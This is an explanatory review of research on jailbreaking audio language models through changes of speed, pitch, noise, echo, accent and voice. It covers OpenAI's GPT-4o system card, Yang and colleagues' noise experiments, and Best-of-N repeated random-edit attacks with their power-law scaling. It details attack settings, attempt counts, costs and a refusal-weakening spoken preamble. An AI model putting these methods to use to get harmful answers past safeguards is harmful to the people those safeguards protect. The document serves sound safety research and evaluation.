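# Audio jailbreaks by accent, tone, speed, pitch and background noise

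## How audio language models take in speech, and what each edit changes

Audio language models like OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio take sound as input directly and answer in text or speech. People use them as voice assistants and to summarise recordings or answer questions about them. Developers train the models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway.

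Many jailbreaks work through the words, as when an attacker wraps a request in a story or hides it among harmless questions. With speech, an attacker can also keep the words and change the sound, by speeding up the recording, raising its pitch, adding crowd noise, or asking in another accent or a frightened voice. A person listening would usually recognise the same request, and researchers have been testing since 2024 whether models still decline it. The attacker needs only to send audio and read the reply, which security researchers call black-box access. The question also matters to ordinary users, who have accents and call from noisy streets. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, raise the concern that safety behaviour may vary with accent, age or recording conditions, which would treat some speakers unfairly.

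### From waveform to answer

Suppose someone asks a four-second question aloud. The microphone produces a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure over time. Many audio language models process this list with parts of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper works at 16,000 numbers per second, so the question becomes 64,000 numbers. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the software then measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new window every 10 milliseconds. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other, which for this question is 400 columns wide. It is called "log-Mel" because the energies are logarithms and the bands follow the Mel scale, which imitates the ear's spacing of pitches.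 Later versions of Whisper use 128 bands.

The audio encoder, a neural network, then turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing a short stretch of sound in context. Whisper's encoder halves the time resolution, which leaves 200 vectors for the four seconds. Radford and colleagues trained it jointly with a decoder that writes transcripts, using 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Developers of audio language models typically drop the decoder and keep the encoder. The training rewarded getting the words right and did not reward identifying the speaker's mood. The encoder still keeps some information beyond the words. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), Gong and colleagues found information about non-speech sounds in its intermediate layers.

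An adapter then maps the encoder's vectors into the space in which the language model represents pieces of text. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two common kinds. A linear projector applies the same simple transformation to every vector. A Q-Former uses a small set of learned queries, each of which collects information from a window of sound and returns one vector. The choice affects how much detail gets through. According to *ALAS* (2025), the open model SALMONN ends up with about three vectors per second, roughly 12 for the whole question, while Qwen2-Audio keeps about 25 per second, or 100. (Accounts of Qwen2-Audio conflict: *ALAS* describes it as having no learned adapter, *MoE Adapter* as having a linear projector.)

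The language model takes these vectors alongside any written text and produces its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. *Voxtral* (2025) describes this arrangement of a Whisper encoder, an adapter and a decoder that writes text. Models that answer in speech need one more stage. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), a component called the Thinker writes the text and another called the Talker turns the Thinker's output into speech.

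Developers are moving away from borrowed encoders. Qwen3.5-Omni uses its own, trained on 40 million hours of audio. *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) explains that general audio understanding needs an encoder that preserves far more of the sound than speech recognition requires. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o takes in audio, so the pipeline above describes open models and is only a guess at how commercial ones work.

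### Why a transcript would stop most of this

The older way to talk to a language model is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text-only language model answers it. The design remains practical because it reuses mature recognisers, but the transcript becomes a bottleneck between speech and language, as *AuRA* (2026) points out. If one person asks a question calmly and another screams it, a good recogniser writes the same sentence for both, so the language model can't tell them apart. A distorted recording can still cause wrong words in the transcript, but the tone, accent and echo themselves don't reach the language model. An audio language model has no transcript step, so whatever the encoder and adapter preserve reaches the same network that produces the refusal or the answer.

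It is less clear how much current models use the extra information. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades that had matched language models and found that Ultravox behaved almost identically to its cascade. The models retained paralinguistic features, meaning everything speech carries besides the words, but did not use them. Qwen2-Audio behaved differently from its cascade, and with background noise the cascades outperformed the speech models. Delivery can still matter for safety, because a feature that a model does not use on useful tasks is still present in its input and can change the odds of a refusal.

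### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually do it once the model can write fluently. They gather harmful requests, supply refusals as the desired answers, and adjust the model's weights until refusals become likely. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is the refusal. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) describes using this method to fit the model to human preferences in general.

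Much of this training happens in text, largely because developers usually build the language model first and add hearing afterwards. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes the adapter's purpose as fitting speech to a model that may have learned from text. Text also requires fewer training examples, since a request that can be written once can be spoken in many different voices, rooms and moods.

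Refusals learned in text can carry over to speech. The developers of DiVA, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3, trained it to respond to speech as it would to the same words in writing. Whether it refuses a spoken request then depends on how closely its response to that particular recording matches its response to the text. There is little direct evidence about the spoken safety data used to train other models. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) hypothesize that spoken attacks succeed more often because of a lack of audio-based safety training, but they did not test this.

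### Signal edits

A signal edit is a change to a finished recording. Free audio software can make one in seconds, and the speaker doesn't need to be present.

Speed edits shorten or lengthen the recording. Speeding it up by plain resampling also raises the pitch, as when a tape runs too fast. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a tool that preserves the pitch. At 1.5 times normal speed, a 200-millisecond syllable lasts 133 milliseconds and fills about 13 columns of the spectrogram instead of 20, so every later stage receives less data for that syllable.

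Pitch edits raise or lower the voice without changing its duration. Shifts are measured in semitones, or twelfths of an octave, and a shift of $\Delta p$ semitones multiplies every frequency by $2^{\Delta p/12}$. Twelve semitones therefore double the pitch, and four raise a 200-hertz voice to about 252 hertz. Some audio tools use cents, which are hundredths of a semitone. Cheng and colleagues call a uniform pitch shift "tone", though most people would take that word to mean the speaker's attitude. Their "intonation" edit roughly imitates a rising voice by cutting the recording into equal segments and raising each by more than the one before, for example by 0, 2, 4 and 6 semitones.

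A volume edit multiplies every sample by a constant $k$. This adds the same amount to every cell of a logarithmic spectrogram, so a moderate change leaves the pattern intact. Extreme changes lose information. A 16-bit recording stores whole numbers up to 32,767, so speech made a thousand times quieter has only about 33 steps either side of zero, while strong amplification can push the peaks past the limit and flatten them. Cheng and colleagues produce "emphasis" by amplifying one stretch of the recording, typically the first second, by a factor of 2, 5 or 10. This only loosely resembles spoken emphasis, because a speaker who stresses a word also changes its pitch and length.

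Added sound may be white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, or machinery, a crowd, music or another person talking. Other talkers are a special case because their words compete with the request. The signal-to-noise ratio gives the loudness of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $P$ is power. Higher values mean cleaner speech. At 0 decibels the speech and noise are equally strong, at 20 the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Published figures don't always follow this convention. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, state the scale backwards in one appendix and correctly in another. Cheng and colleagues give −30 decibels for their background noise, which would normally mean that the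 noise was a thousand times as powerful as the speech. They probably mean that the noise was 30 decibels below the speech.

Echo adds one delayed, weaker copy of the recording to itself: $x(t) + \alpha\, x(t-\Delta t)$. Roh and colleagues typically set the copy at 0.3 times the original amplitude and delayed it by about 0.2 seconds. Reverberation is the dense overlap of reflections that a room produces. Software simulates it by convolving the recording with an impulse response, which is the sound a space returns after a single sharp click. Convolution replaces each sample of the speech with a copy of that response, scaled by the sample, and adds the copies together. Roh and colleagues used impulse responses for an ordinary room, a railway setting and the resonance of an electric guitar. On the spectrogram, echo appears as a faint repeat, and reverberation smears each sound into the ones that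 follow.

Their "whisper" effect is also a signal edit. They made the recording quieter, filtered out high frequencies and mixed in a little white noise for breath. A person who really whispers stops the vocal folds from vibrating, which removes the pitch of the voice altogether, and the filter does not do that. (The effect has nothing to do with OpenAI's Whisper.)

### Changes of delivery

Delivery is the accent, tone, emotion, emphasis and speaking rate of a spoken request, and whether it is whispered. An accent changes only some vowels and consonants and has its own rhythm, so a simple filter applied to the whole recording cannot produce one. Changing the delivery requires a new performance by a speaker or speech synthesiser, or a voice-conversion system that rebuilds the recording in another voice.

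That makes experiments on delivery harder to interpret than experiments on signal edits. A researcher can shift the pitch of one recording by four semitones and hold everything else fixed, but two accents from a synthesiser usually mean two voices, which may also differ in pace, clarity and apparent age. Roh and colleagues tested "natural" accents, from synthetic voices trained on varieties of English such as Kenyan or Singaporean, and "synthetic" accents, from voices built for another language, such as Korean or Arabic, reading English text. Cheng and colleagues converted recordings into the voices of three celebrities and called this "accent", though it changes the speaker's identity at least as much. For emotion, they used a speech generator that can laugh or scream. Feng and colleagues group changes of spoken language with accent and emotion, but translation replaces the words, so it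 doesn't hold the request fixed as a pitch shift does.

### Noise optimised against a model

A different kind of attack can also leave the words unchanged, and it is easily confused with these edits because both may involve adding noise. The attacker uses the model's weights to compute, for every sample of the waveform, which tiny change would make a harmful answer more probable. Repeating the calculation many times produces a perturbation that may be barely audible and that exploits that particular model. Some variants search for sounds that work across many requests. Such attacks require expertise and usually access to the model's internals, whereas adding crowd noise from a sound library requires neither, and the noise isn't tailored to the model. Feng and colleagues accordingly separate "adversarial signal" attacks from "signal transforms". The experiments on accent, tone, speed, pitch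 and background noise concern ordinary changes that anyone could make or that could happen by accident.

### How researchers score an attack

A test starts from a fixed list of harmful requests. AdvBench contains 520 harmful instructions, and HarmBench is a similar collection from which Hughes and colleagues took 159 direct requests. Both began as text, so researchers have people or a speech synthesiser read them aloud. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that get a harmful answer. It needs to be compared with the unedited baseline, the rate for the same spoken requests without edits, because a model that answers 30% of edited requests may have answered 29% of the originals. Studies of defences also report the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

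Thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so a judge model labels the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and also required an answer of more than 50 words so that a brief acknowledgement would not count. They had three volunteers grade each model's answers to 262 unedited recordings. For SALMONN-7B, the classifier counted 83 successes and the volunteers 94, 91 and 89. For GPT-4o's audio version, it counted 2 and the volunteers 5, 3 and 6. These gaps are small in percentage points, but when a model rarely fails, the choice of judge can double or triple the reported rate. Judges can also overcount. Hughes and colleagues found that theirs, GPT-4o with a grading prompt, sometimes flagged answers that only restated the request, and they reviewed every apparent success by hand. A harmful label also doesn't show whether the model recognized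 the words correctly, which studies check with transcripts.

The number of attempts changes the result more than any of this. Cheng and colleagues' main benchmark allows one attempt per edited recording. Other tests count a success if any of many attempts works, as in Best-of-N, which asks the same request up to $N$ times with new random edits each time. If a request has probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

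$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $N = 100$ this comes to about 87%, so two papers could correctly report scores of 2% and 87% for the same model.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of the judge's mistakes in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, then over a thousand attempts per request it would mark about 63% of requests as broken, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

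The 87% figure also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose half the requests get a harmful answer 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average per attempt is still 2%, but after 100 attempts only about 49% of the requests have succeeded, and further attempts add almost nothing. Real requests do vary in difficulty, and Hughes and colleagues found that largely the same ones were hard to break across models. A single-attempt rate therefore cannot predict how often repeated attempts will succeed against a model.

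## The first tests in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o system card and harmful questions amid distracting noise

The first published tests date from 2024. In August, OpenAI described its tests of GPT-4o's voice mode and mentioned that noise and echo seemed to weaken the model's safety behaviour. In October, researchers at Monash University reported how five other models answered harmful questions asked aloud, and how four of them answered typed questions accompanied by noise. Developers have since released newer voice models, and later studies have measured the effect of noise on speech more directly.

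### How OpenAI tested spoken refusals

A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and pre-release tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that processes text, images and sound in a single neural network.

OpenAI already had text tests of whether a model gives prohibited answers. To reuse them for voice, it had Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, read the prompts aloud to GPT-4o, and scored a transcript of the model's reply with an automatic classifier. It also reported GPT-4o's scores on the same prompts in text. On avoiding unsafe answers, where 1 is a perfect score, GPT-4o got 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio. On answering harmless requests instead of refusing them, it got 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text carried over to audio.

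The card gives two sets of safety scores. The web version and the PDF's appendix both list 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the other set differs. In both sets, audio is within two points of text, but without the number of prompts it is impossible to tell whether a two-point gap is meaningful.

OpenAI also ran a moderation classifier over transcripts of the user's speech and the model's reply, and blocked the output when it found certain severe kinds of content. OpenAI did not say whether this filter was on during the tests, so the scores could be for the model alone or for the model with its filter. The difference matters for edited speech because the filter works from a transcript and, like a cascade, does not detect the tone of a request.

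OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices so that its behaviour would not depend on who was speaking. To test this across accents, it used Voice Engine to generate the user's side of conversations in 3 of its own voices and in 27 others based on samples of English speakers from a wide range of countries. On knowledge and common-sense questions, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices. On safety, OpenAI wrote: "we do not find that the model behavior varies across different voices."

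This is reasonable evidence that clean, accented English did not weaken GPT-4o's refusals much in 2024. It does not cover other languages, and it depends on how faithfully the synthesiser reproduced each accent. OpenAI also tested the voices without distortion, whereas Roh and colleagues later combined accents with echo, reverberation and whispering, which is closer to what an attacker would try.

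### Poor audio, noise and echo

OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech leaves out much of what real users' audio contains. Its automated tests did not cover intonation, mood, background noise or people talking over each other, all of which could change the model's behaviour.

More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions of GPT-4o from March to June 2024. In the last phase, 65 testers talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app. From this work and its own internal testing, OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence of decreases in safety robustness through audio perturbations", such as low-quality recordings, background noise and echo. Interrupting the model while it was speaking, deliberately or not, had a similar effect. OpenAI listed these among the problems for which its safeguards were at an early stage or still in development.

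The system card gave no count of failures, no noise levels and no comparison with the same requests in clean audio. A tester who tries a request several times and succeeds in a noisy room may credit the noise when the model would have answered on that attempt anyway. The noise may also have led the model to mishear the request as something harmless. The report still deserves some weight because it comes from the developer, which had reason to hope the weakness did not exist.

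Noise seems to have caused at least one other kind of failure. In rare cases GPT-4o started imitating the user's voice. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages from noisy places, such as a car where the driver was using the model hands-free.

### The same questions, typed and spoken

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between text and speech. They had Google's speech synthesiser read aloud 350 harmful questions on seven subjects, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and four open models (Alibaba's Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, and two sizes of SALMONN). They asked each question five times, labelled the answers with Llama Guard 3, and averaged three runs of the whole experiment.

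Their best-known figure is an average attack success rate of 69.14% for spoken questions on the four open models. A question counts as a success if any of its five attempts got a harmful answer. If each attempt is counted separately, the average is about 51%.

The gap between the two counts shows how much the questions differed in difficulty. Qwen2-Audio gave a harmful answer on 28% of attempts. If that chance had been the same for every question, five independent attempts would have succeeded on about 81% of questions, but the actual figure was 57%. Qwen2-Audio's rate also varied widely by subject, at 72% for physical harm and 33% for the subject on which it did best.

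Yang and colleagues sent each spoken question with a written instruction asking for detailed steps in answer to it. A request for steps might make a model more compliant whether the question is spoken or typed, so they also tested each question as text, both alone and with nearly the same instruction. The percentages below are the share of questions that got a harmful answer at least once in five attempts.

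| Model | Typed alone | Typed, with request for steps | Spoken, with written request for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7 | 44.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0 | 28.5 | 56.7 |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8 | 63.9 | 67.3 |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

On average across the four open models, adding the request for steps in text raises the rate from 30% to 52%, and speaking the question then raises it to 69%. More than half of the total increase therefore comes from the wording, and attributing all of it to speech overstates the effect of speech by a factor of about two.

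Speech added 33 points for Qwen-Audio and 28 for Qwen2-Audio, but only 3 and 5 for the two SALMONN models, probably because SALMONN rarely refused to begin with. Its developers built it on Vicuna, a text model without safety training, and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna gave harmful answers to 68% of the questions typed alone. Yang and colleagues found that SALMONN's harmful and harmless answers mostly began with the same words. They concluded that it was trying to answer everything and often wandering off the subject, so its lower figures don't show that it was safer. Qwen2-Audio's harmless answers were mostly explicit refusals.

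The two Qwen models are therefore the better test of whether refusal training still works when questions are spoken. Both were built from Qwen-7B-Chat, a text model that gave harmful answers to 8% of the questions when they were typed alone. Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to about 20% of the typed questions, so adding audio input had already weakened the model's refusals even for text.

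In an appendix to the 2025 conference version, Yang and colleagues sent Qwen2-Audio the spoken questions with no written instruction. It gave a harmful answer to 25% of them, only about 4 percentage points more than when they typed the questions alone. Speaking the questions therefore had little effect by itself, but it greatly increased harmful answers when combined with a written request for steps. The model's refusals may have depended mainly on the written text, which looked harmless, though the experiment can't confirm this. Even so, the result means that two studies could report very different risks for the same spoken question because of a single line of accompanying text.

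Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to about 6 of the 350 spoken questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemini's separate safety filter and its training on several kinds of input from the start may have helped, but they could not check this. OpenAI reported a similar result for GPT-4o, which was also trained on text and sound together and has filters around it. The abstract's figure of 70.67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from a different, speech-specific attack that spelled out a harmful word letter by letter and added a written jailbreak prompt, so it does not measure the effect of speech or noise alone.

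The judge, Llama Guard 3, adds some uncertainty to all of these numbers. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it agreed well with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). They also warn that false alarms may have made their rates slightly too high.

### Noise next to a typed question

In the noise experiment, Yang and colleagues typed each question and attached a separate 2- to 14-second sound clip with no speech in it, rather than adding noise to spoken questions. They tested the four open models but not Gemini.

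They used three kinds of clip. The first was silence, a waveform of zeros. The second was random noise with the same average and variance as their recordings of the spoken questions, so it was about as loud as speech. The third was random noise with a variance of 1, which is far louder than any normal recording. Audio software usually stores samples as numbers between −1 and 1, and about a third of the samples in this clip would fall outside that range.

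Qwen-Audio was affected most. Its attack success rate was 19.7% with no clip and changed by up to 32.58 percentage points with one. That change must have been a rise, to about 52%, because the rate couldn't have fallen that far. Even silence changed the model's behaviour, and the effect depended on the length of the clip.

For the other models, Yang and colleagues published charts without exact values. Qwen2-Audio started at 21% and ranged from the high teens to the low thirties, and silence affected it too. SALMONN-13B started at 45% and rose no further than the mid-fifties. SALMONN-7B changed least, from 33% to at most the high thirties. Silence barely affected either SALMONN model, but random noise raised their rates at every length. The smallest changes are hard to interpret, because two points is seven questions out of 350.

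A silent clip contains nothing that could distract a listener, so at least some of the effect on the Qwen models must come from the mere presence of audio in the input. Mishearing can't explain the effect because the question arrived as text, so the weakness is in the refusals.

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for the same question with and without a clip. Noise moved the vectors into a cluster separate from the text-only questions. Silence did the same in the Qwen models, but in SALMONN it shifted the vectors gradually further as the clip got longer. The researchers argue that refusals become unpredictable once a question's vector falls in an unfamiliar region. This fits the results, but the evidence is a t-SNE plot, which reduces vectors with thousands of dimensions to two and does not preserve the distances between clusters. The plot shows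 that the models represent the two inputs differently, but not that this difference causes harmful answers.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when someone asks a question aloud on a busy street. Testing that would require mixing noise into speech at a known signal-to-noise ratio and comparing the results with those for the same speech in clean audio. Yang and colleagues tested typed questions with and without noise, and clean spoken questions, but no noisy spoken ones. OpenAI's evidence on noisy speech was only anecdotal.

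Hughes and colleagues later supplied the missing case with Best-of-N, as did Cheng and colleagues with single edits compared against an unedited baseline. By August 2026, researchers had automated the search for attacks, as in *ARENA* (2026), a closed-loop system for attacking audio language models. Cheng and colleagues' comparisons have replaced Yang and colleagues' figure of 32.58 points as the measure of how much noise in a spoken request weakens refusals, because Yang and colleagues measured the effect of an unrelated clip on a typed question.

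## Best-of-N: many random edits of the same spoken request

Hughes and colleagues ran the test that Yang and colleagues had left out, mixing noise into spoken requests at known signal-to-noise ratios and comparing the answers with those to clean speech. They did the same for speed, pitch, volume, reverberation and different voices. No single edit made much difference. They then repeated each request up to thousands of times, with a new random combination of edits on every attempt, and all four audio models eventually gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. They discovered this method, Best-of-N, while testing audio models and also applied it to typed text and images.

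### How the attack works

Hughes and colleagues used recordings of people reading aloud the 159 direct requests from HarmBench. They attacked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o through its Realtime API (the interface developers use to build live voice conversations), and the open model DiVA. They switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because an attacker would do the same. GPT-4o replies in both speech and text, and they judged the text.

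For each attempt, software draws six random numbers, scales each into a setting for one edit, and applies the edits in a fixed order: speed, pitch, background speech, background noise, volume and background music. The attacker sends the edited recording to the model, and a judge model grades the answer. If the answer is harmful, the attack on that request ends. Otherwise the software draws six new numbers and tries again, up to 7,200 times. Nothing from a failed attempt carries over to the next, so an attacker could run many attempts at once.

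The random numbers come from a bell curve, so extreme edits are rare. About two-thirds of draws leave the speed between 0.77 and 1.3 times normal, and about two-thirds leave the pitch within five semitones of the original. The nominal limits are one-third to three times normal speed, and 20 semitones up or down. The researchers used one recording each of background speech, noise and music throughout, so only the loudness of these sounds varied.

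The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −10 to 30 decibels, with an average of 10. On the usual scale, the average setting makes the request ten times as powerful as each background sound and about three times as powerful as all of them together, which fits the researchers' stated aim of keeping requests intelligible. One appendix describes the scale backwards. If that description were right, the noise would be ten times as powerful as the speech on a typical attempt.

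The researchers added rules to catch the judge's common mistakes, excluding answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that nearly repeated the request, and answers in which the model tried to decode the audio as a hidden message. The hand review that followed can make the final rates slightly too low, because the attack stopped when the judge raised a false alarm, and the researchers counted it as a failure without resuming it. Their standard for success tends to raise the rates, because they counted any information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete.

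### One edit at a time

To test single edits, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human readers with a synthetic American voice from ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company. They tried each edit over a wide range of settings. The largest gain over the unedited voice, across all models and settings, was about 5 percentage points.

| Change | Range tested | Effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
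| Speed | 0.25 to 4 times normal | Near zero above 3 times normal; otherwise small gains that differed by model |
| Pitch | 10 semitones down to 10 up | No pattern, with a few spikes, mostly for DiVA |
| Volume | 0.01 to 100 times the original | No strong trend |
| Background speech | −25 to 25 decibels | Rarely any gain |
| Background noise or music | −25 to 25 decibels | Highest when the request was louder than the background |
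| Reverberation | Rooms of several sizes | Minimal |
| Accent or tone of voice | A range of synthetic voices | At most 5 points for Gemini, more variation for DiVA |

With 159 requests, 5 percentage points is about eight requests. OpenAI's API usage limits restricted the GPT-4o test to 74 requests, so 5 points there is about four.

Some of these gains could be luck, because 5 points is the best result from many settings. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 159 requests. Chance alone moves that rate by about 1.1 points from one run to the next, so the highest of 20 settings would be about two points above the true rate even if no edit had any effect.

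The researchers think the drop at high speed occurred because the recordings became too difficult to understand, and a model can't help with a request it can't make out. They give a similar reason for background speech, which may confuse the model about what the speaker is asking. An edit therefore has to change the sound without hiding the request, and edits within that limit had little effect on the models. The researchers suggest that developers had already included ordinary distortions in training.

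The accent result matches OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, but noise has a much weaker effect than OpenAI's anecdotes suggest. The effect is also weaker than the one Yang and colleagues measured with other models and typed questions.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini could identify the edits. Both models recognised changes in speed and the presence of background speech. They often described recordings as identical when the volume or reverberation differed, and their answers about pitch were right about half the time. GPT-4o noticed background noise and music but misidentified them, possibly because its speech-detection software interferes with other sounds. These results do not show which edits affect refusals, because a model may answer two recordings differently even when it can't describe the difference between them.

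### Combined edits and thousands of attempts

After up to 7,200 attempts per request with all six edits combined, the attack success rate was 87% for DiVA, 71% for GPT-4o, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 59% (about 94 of 159 requests) for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Four months earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-4o's voice mode a score of 0.93 out of 1 for avoiding unsafe answers to clean speech. The two results are compatible because even a small chance of failure per attempt adds up over thousands of attempts.

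Hughes and colleagues also ran the attack on the same requests in two other forms, typed text and pictures of text. The percentages below are attack success rates after 7,200 attempts.

| Model | Speech | Typed text | Picture of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59 | 48 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71 | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 87 | 56 |

Both Gemini models failed most often on speech, but GPT-4o failed more often on typed text than on speech. The comparison isn't exact, because the edits differ between the columns. For text, the researchers scrambled letters, changed some characters and capitalised at random, and there is no way to say how much scrambling equals a pitch shift of five semitones. They also tested GPT-4o on speech through a separate interface, which may not run exactly the same model as the text interface.

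Repetition alone could explain part of these rates. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At the temperature of 1 that the researchers used, the same recording can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. To measure this effect, they also sent each unedited recording 500 times. After 500 attempts, random edits got harmful answers to 3 times as many requests as the unedited recordings did on GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate with edits also climbed more steeply, so the gap should widen with more attempts.

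When the researchers applied the same edits on every attempt, the success rate kept rising, but much more slowly than with random edits. A moderate spread of random settings worked better than a narrower or wider one, and six edits worked better than four. The attack still worked on all the audio models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in a model's choice of words, though it lost more effectiveness than it did with text or images. New edits can therefore change the answer even when the model has little randomness of its own, but the attack relies more on that randomness for speech than for text or images.

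The researchers also used an automated search to write a spoken preamble designed to weaken refusals, and put it before each request. This raised the attack's success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59% to 87%, and 31 attempts were enough to match what edits alone had achieved after 6,000. The gain is larger than that from any single edit of the sound, and it resembles the effect of the written request for steps in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

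Hughes and colleagues posted the paper on 4 December 2024, revised it two weeks later, and published a peer-reviewed version at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. In that version's abstract, they add that the method also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In an online discussion, they reported a 69.2% success rate for typed requests to the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. Their speech results still cover only four models from 2024, though later researchers have rerun the attack on a wider set of open models.

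### A formula for the success rate

The researchers wanted to predict what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. They found that the attack success rate followed a simple curve for most models:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The left side is large when the success rate is near zero and shrinks to zero as the rate approaches 100%. The formula is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, so its graph is a straight line with slope $-b$ when both axes are logarithmic.

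The paper gives exact intermediate figures only for typed text, so the following example uses GPT-4o with text. The success rate was 49.37% after 100 attempts and 87.36% after 7,200. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.706 and 0.135. The first is 5.22 times the second, and the number of attempts grew by a factor of 72, so

$$b = \frac{\ln 5.22}{\ln 72} \approx 0.39$$

With this slope, increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies the left side by $10^{-0.39}$, or about 0.41. At 1,000 attempts, the left side should be about 0.29, which corresponds to a success rate of about 75%. The observed rate was 74.4%. At 10,000 attempts, the predicted rate is 88.8% and the observed rate was 88.7%.

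By the same formula, raising the success rate from 87% to 95% would take about 88,000 attempts per request, twelve times as many as the researchers made. The first hundred attempts are much better value. On GPT-4o with text, they cost about \$9 and succeeded on about half the requests, while 7,200 attempts cost about \$624. Live voice cost more, and the researchers left GPT-4o out of one speech experiment for that reason.

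To test how well the formula forecasts success rates, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final rate. For speech, the predictions for 7,200 attempts were off by 2.5 percentage points on average. The average error was 4.4 points for text and 6.3 for images. The forecasts were usually too low for models that ended with high success rates.

The points on these curves are averages over 100 simulated runs. Because a real run is expensive, the researchers simulated them by shuffling the recorded attempts for each request. The attack stopped at its first success, so the record for a broken request has its one success at the end, and shuffling moves it on average to about the middle. This may make the attack look faster than it was. Shuffling does not change the final rates, but it could change the rates at small $N$ and therefore the fitted slope.

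### Why unequal requests produce such a curve

A power law is surprising at first. If each attempt at a single request has a fixed chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers. The reanalysis confirmed that each request on its own follows the exponential rule. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because some requests are far harder than others.

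The table illustrates this with four equal groups of requests, each with a different chance of success per attempt. The entries give the percentage of requests broken after a given number of attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 63 |
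| All requests | 19 | 43 | 68 | 91 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks the rest of one group and starts to break the next, so the total rises by a steady 23 to 25 points. If every request instead had the average 2.8% chance of breaking on each attempt, the attack would break 94% of them within 100 attempts. Real requests do seem to vary in this way. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of attempts needed to break a request was spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests took between 10 and 100 attempts as took between 100 and 1,000.

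Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more exact version. The average follows a power law with slope $b$ if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of requests with a very small chance $p$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. With GPT-4o's slope of 0.39, about 41% as many requests have a chance below one in ten thousand as have a chance below one in a thousand. Very hard requests therefore become rarer slowly enough to hold the average back for a long time. The result also explains why the rate for Llama 3 8B, a text model from Meta, rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within its budget, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, so there were no very hard requests left to slow the average.

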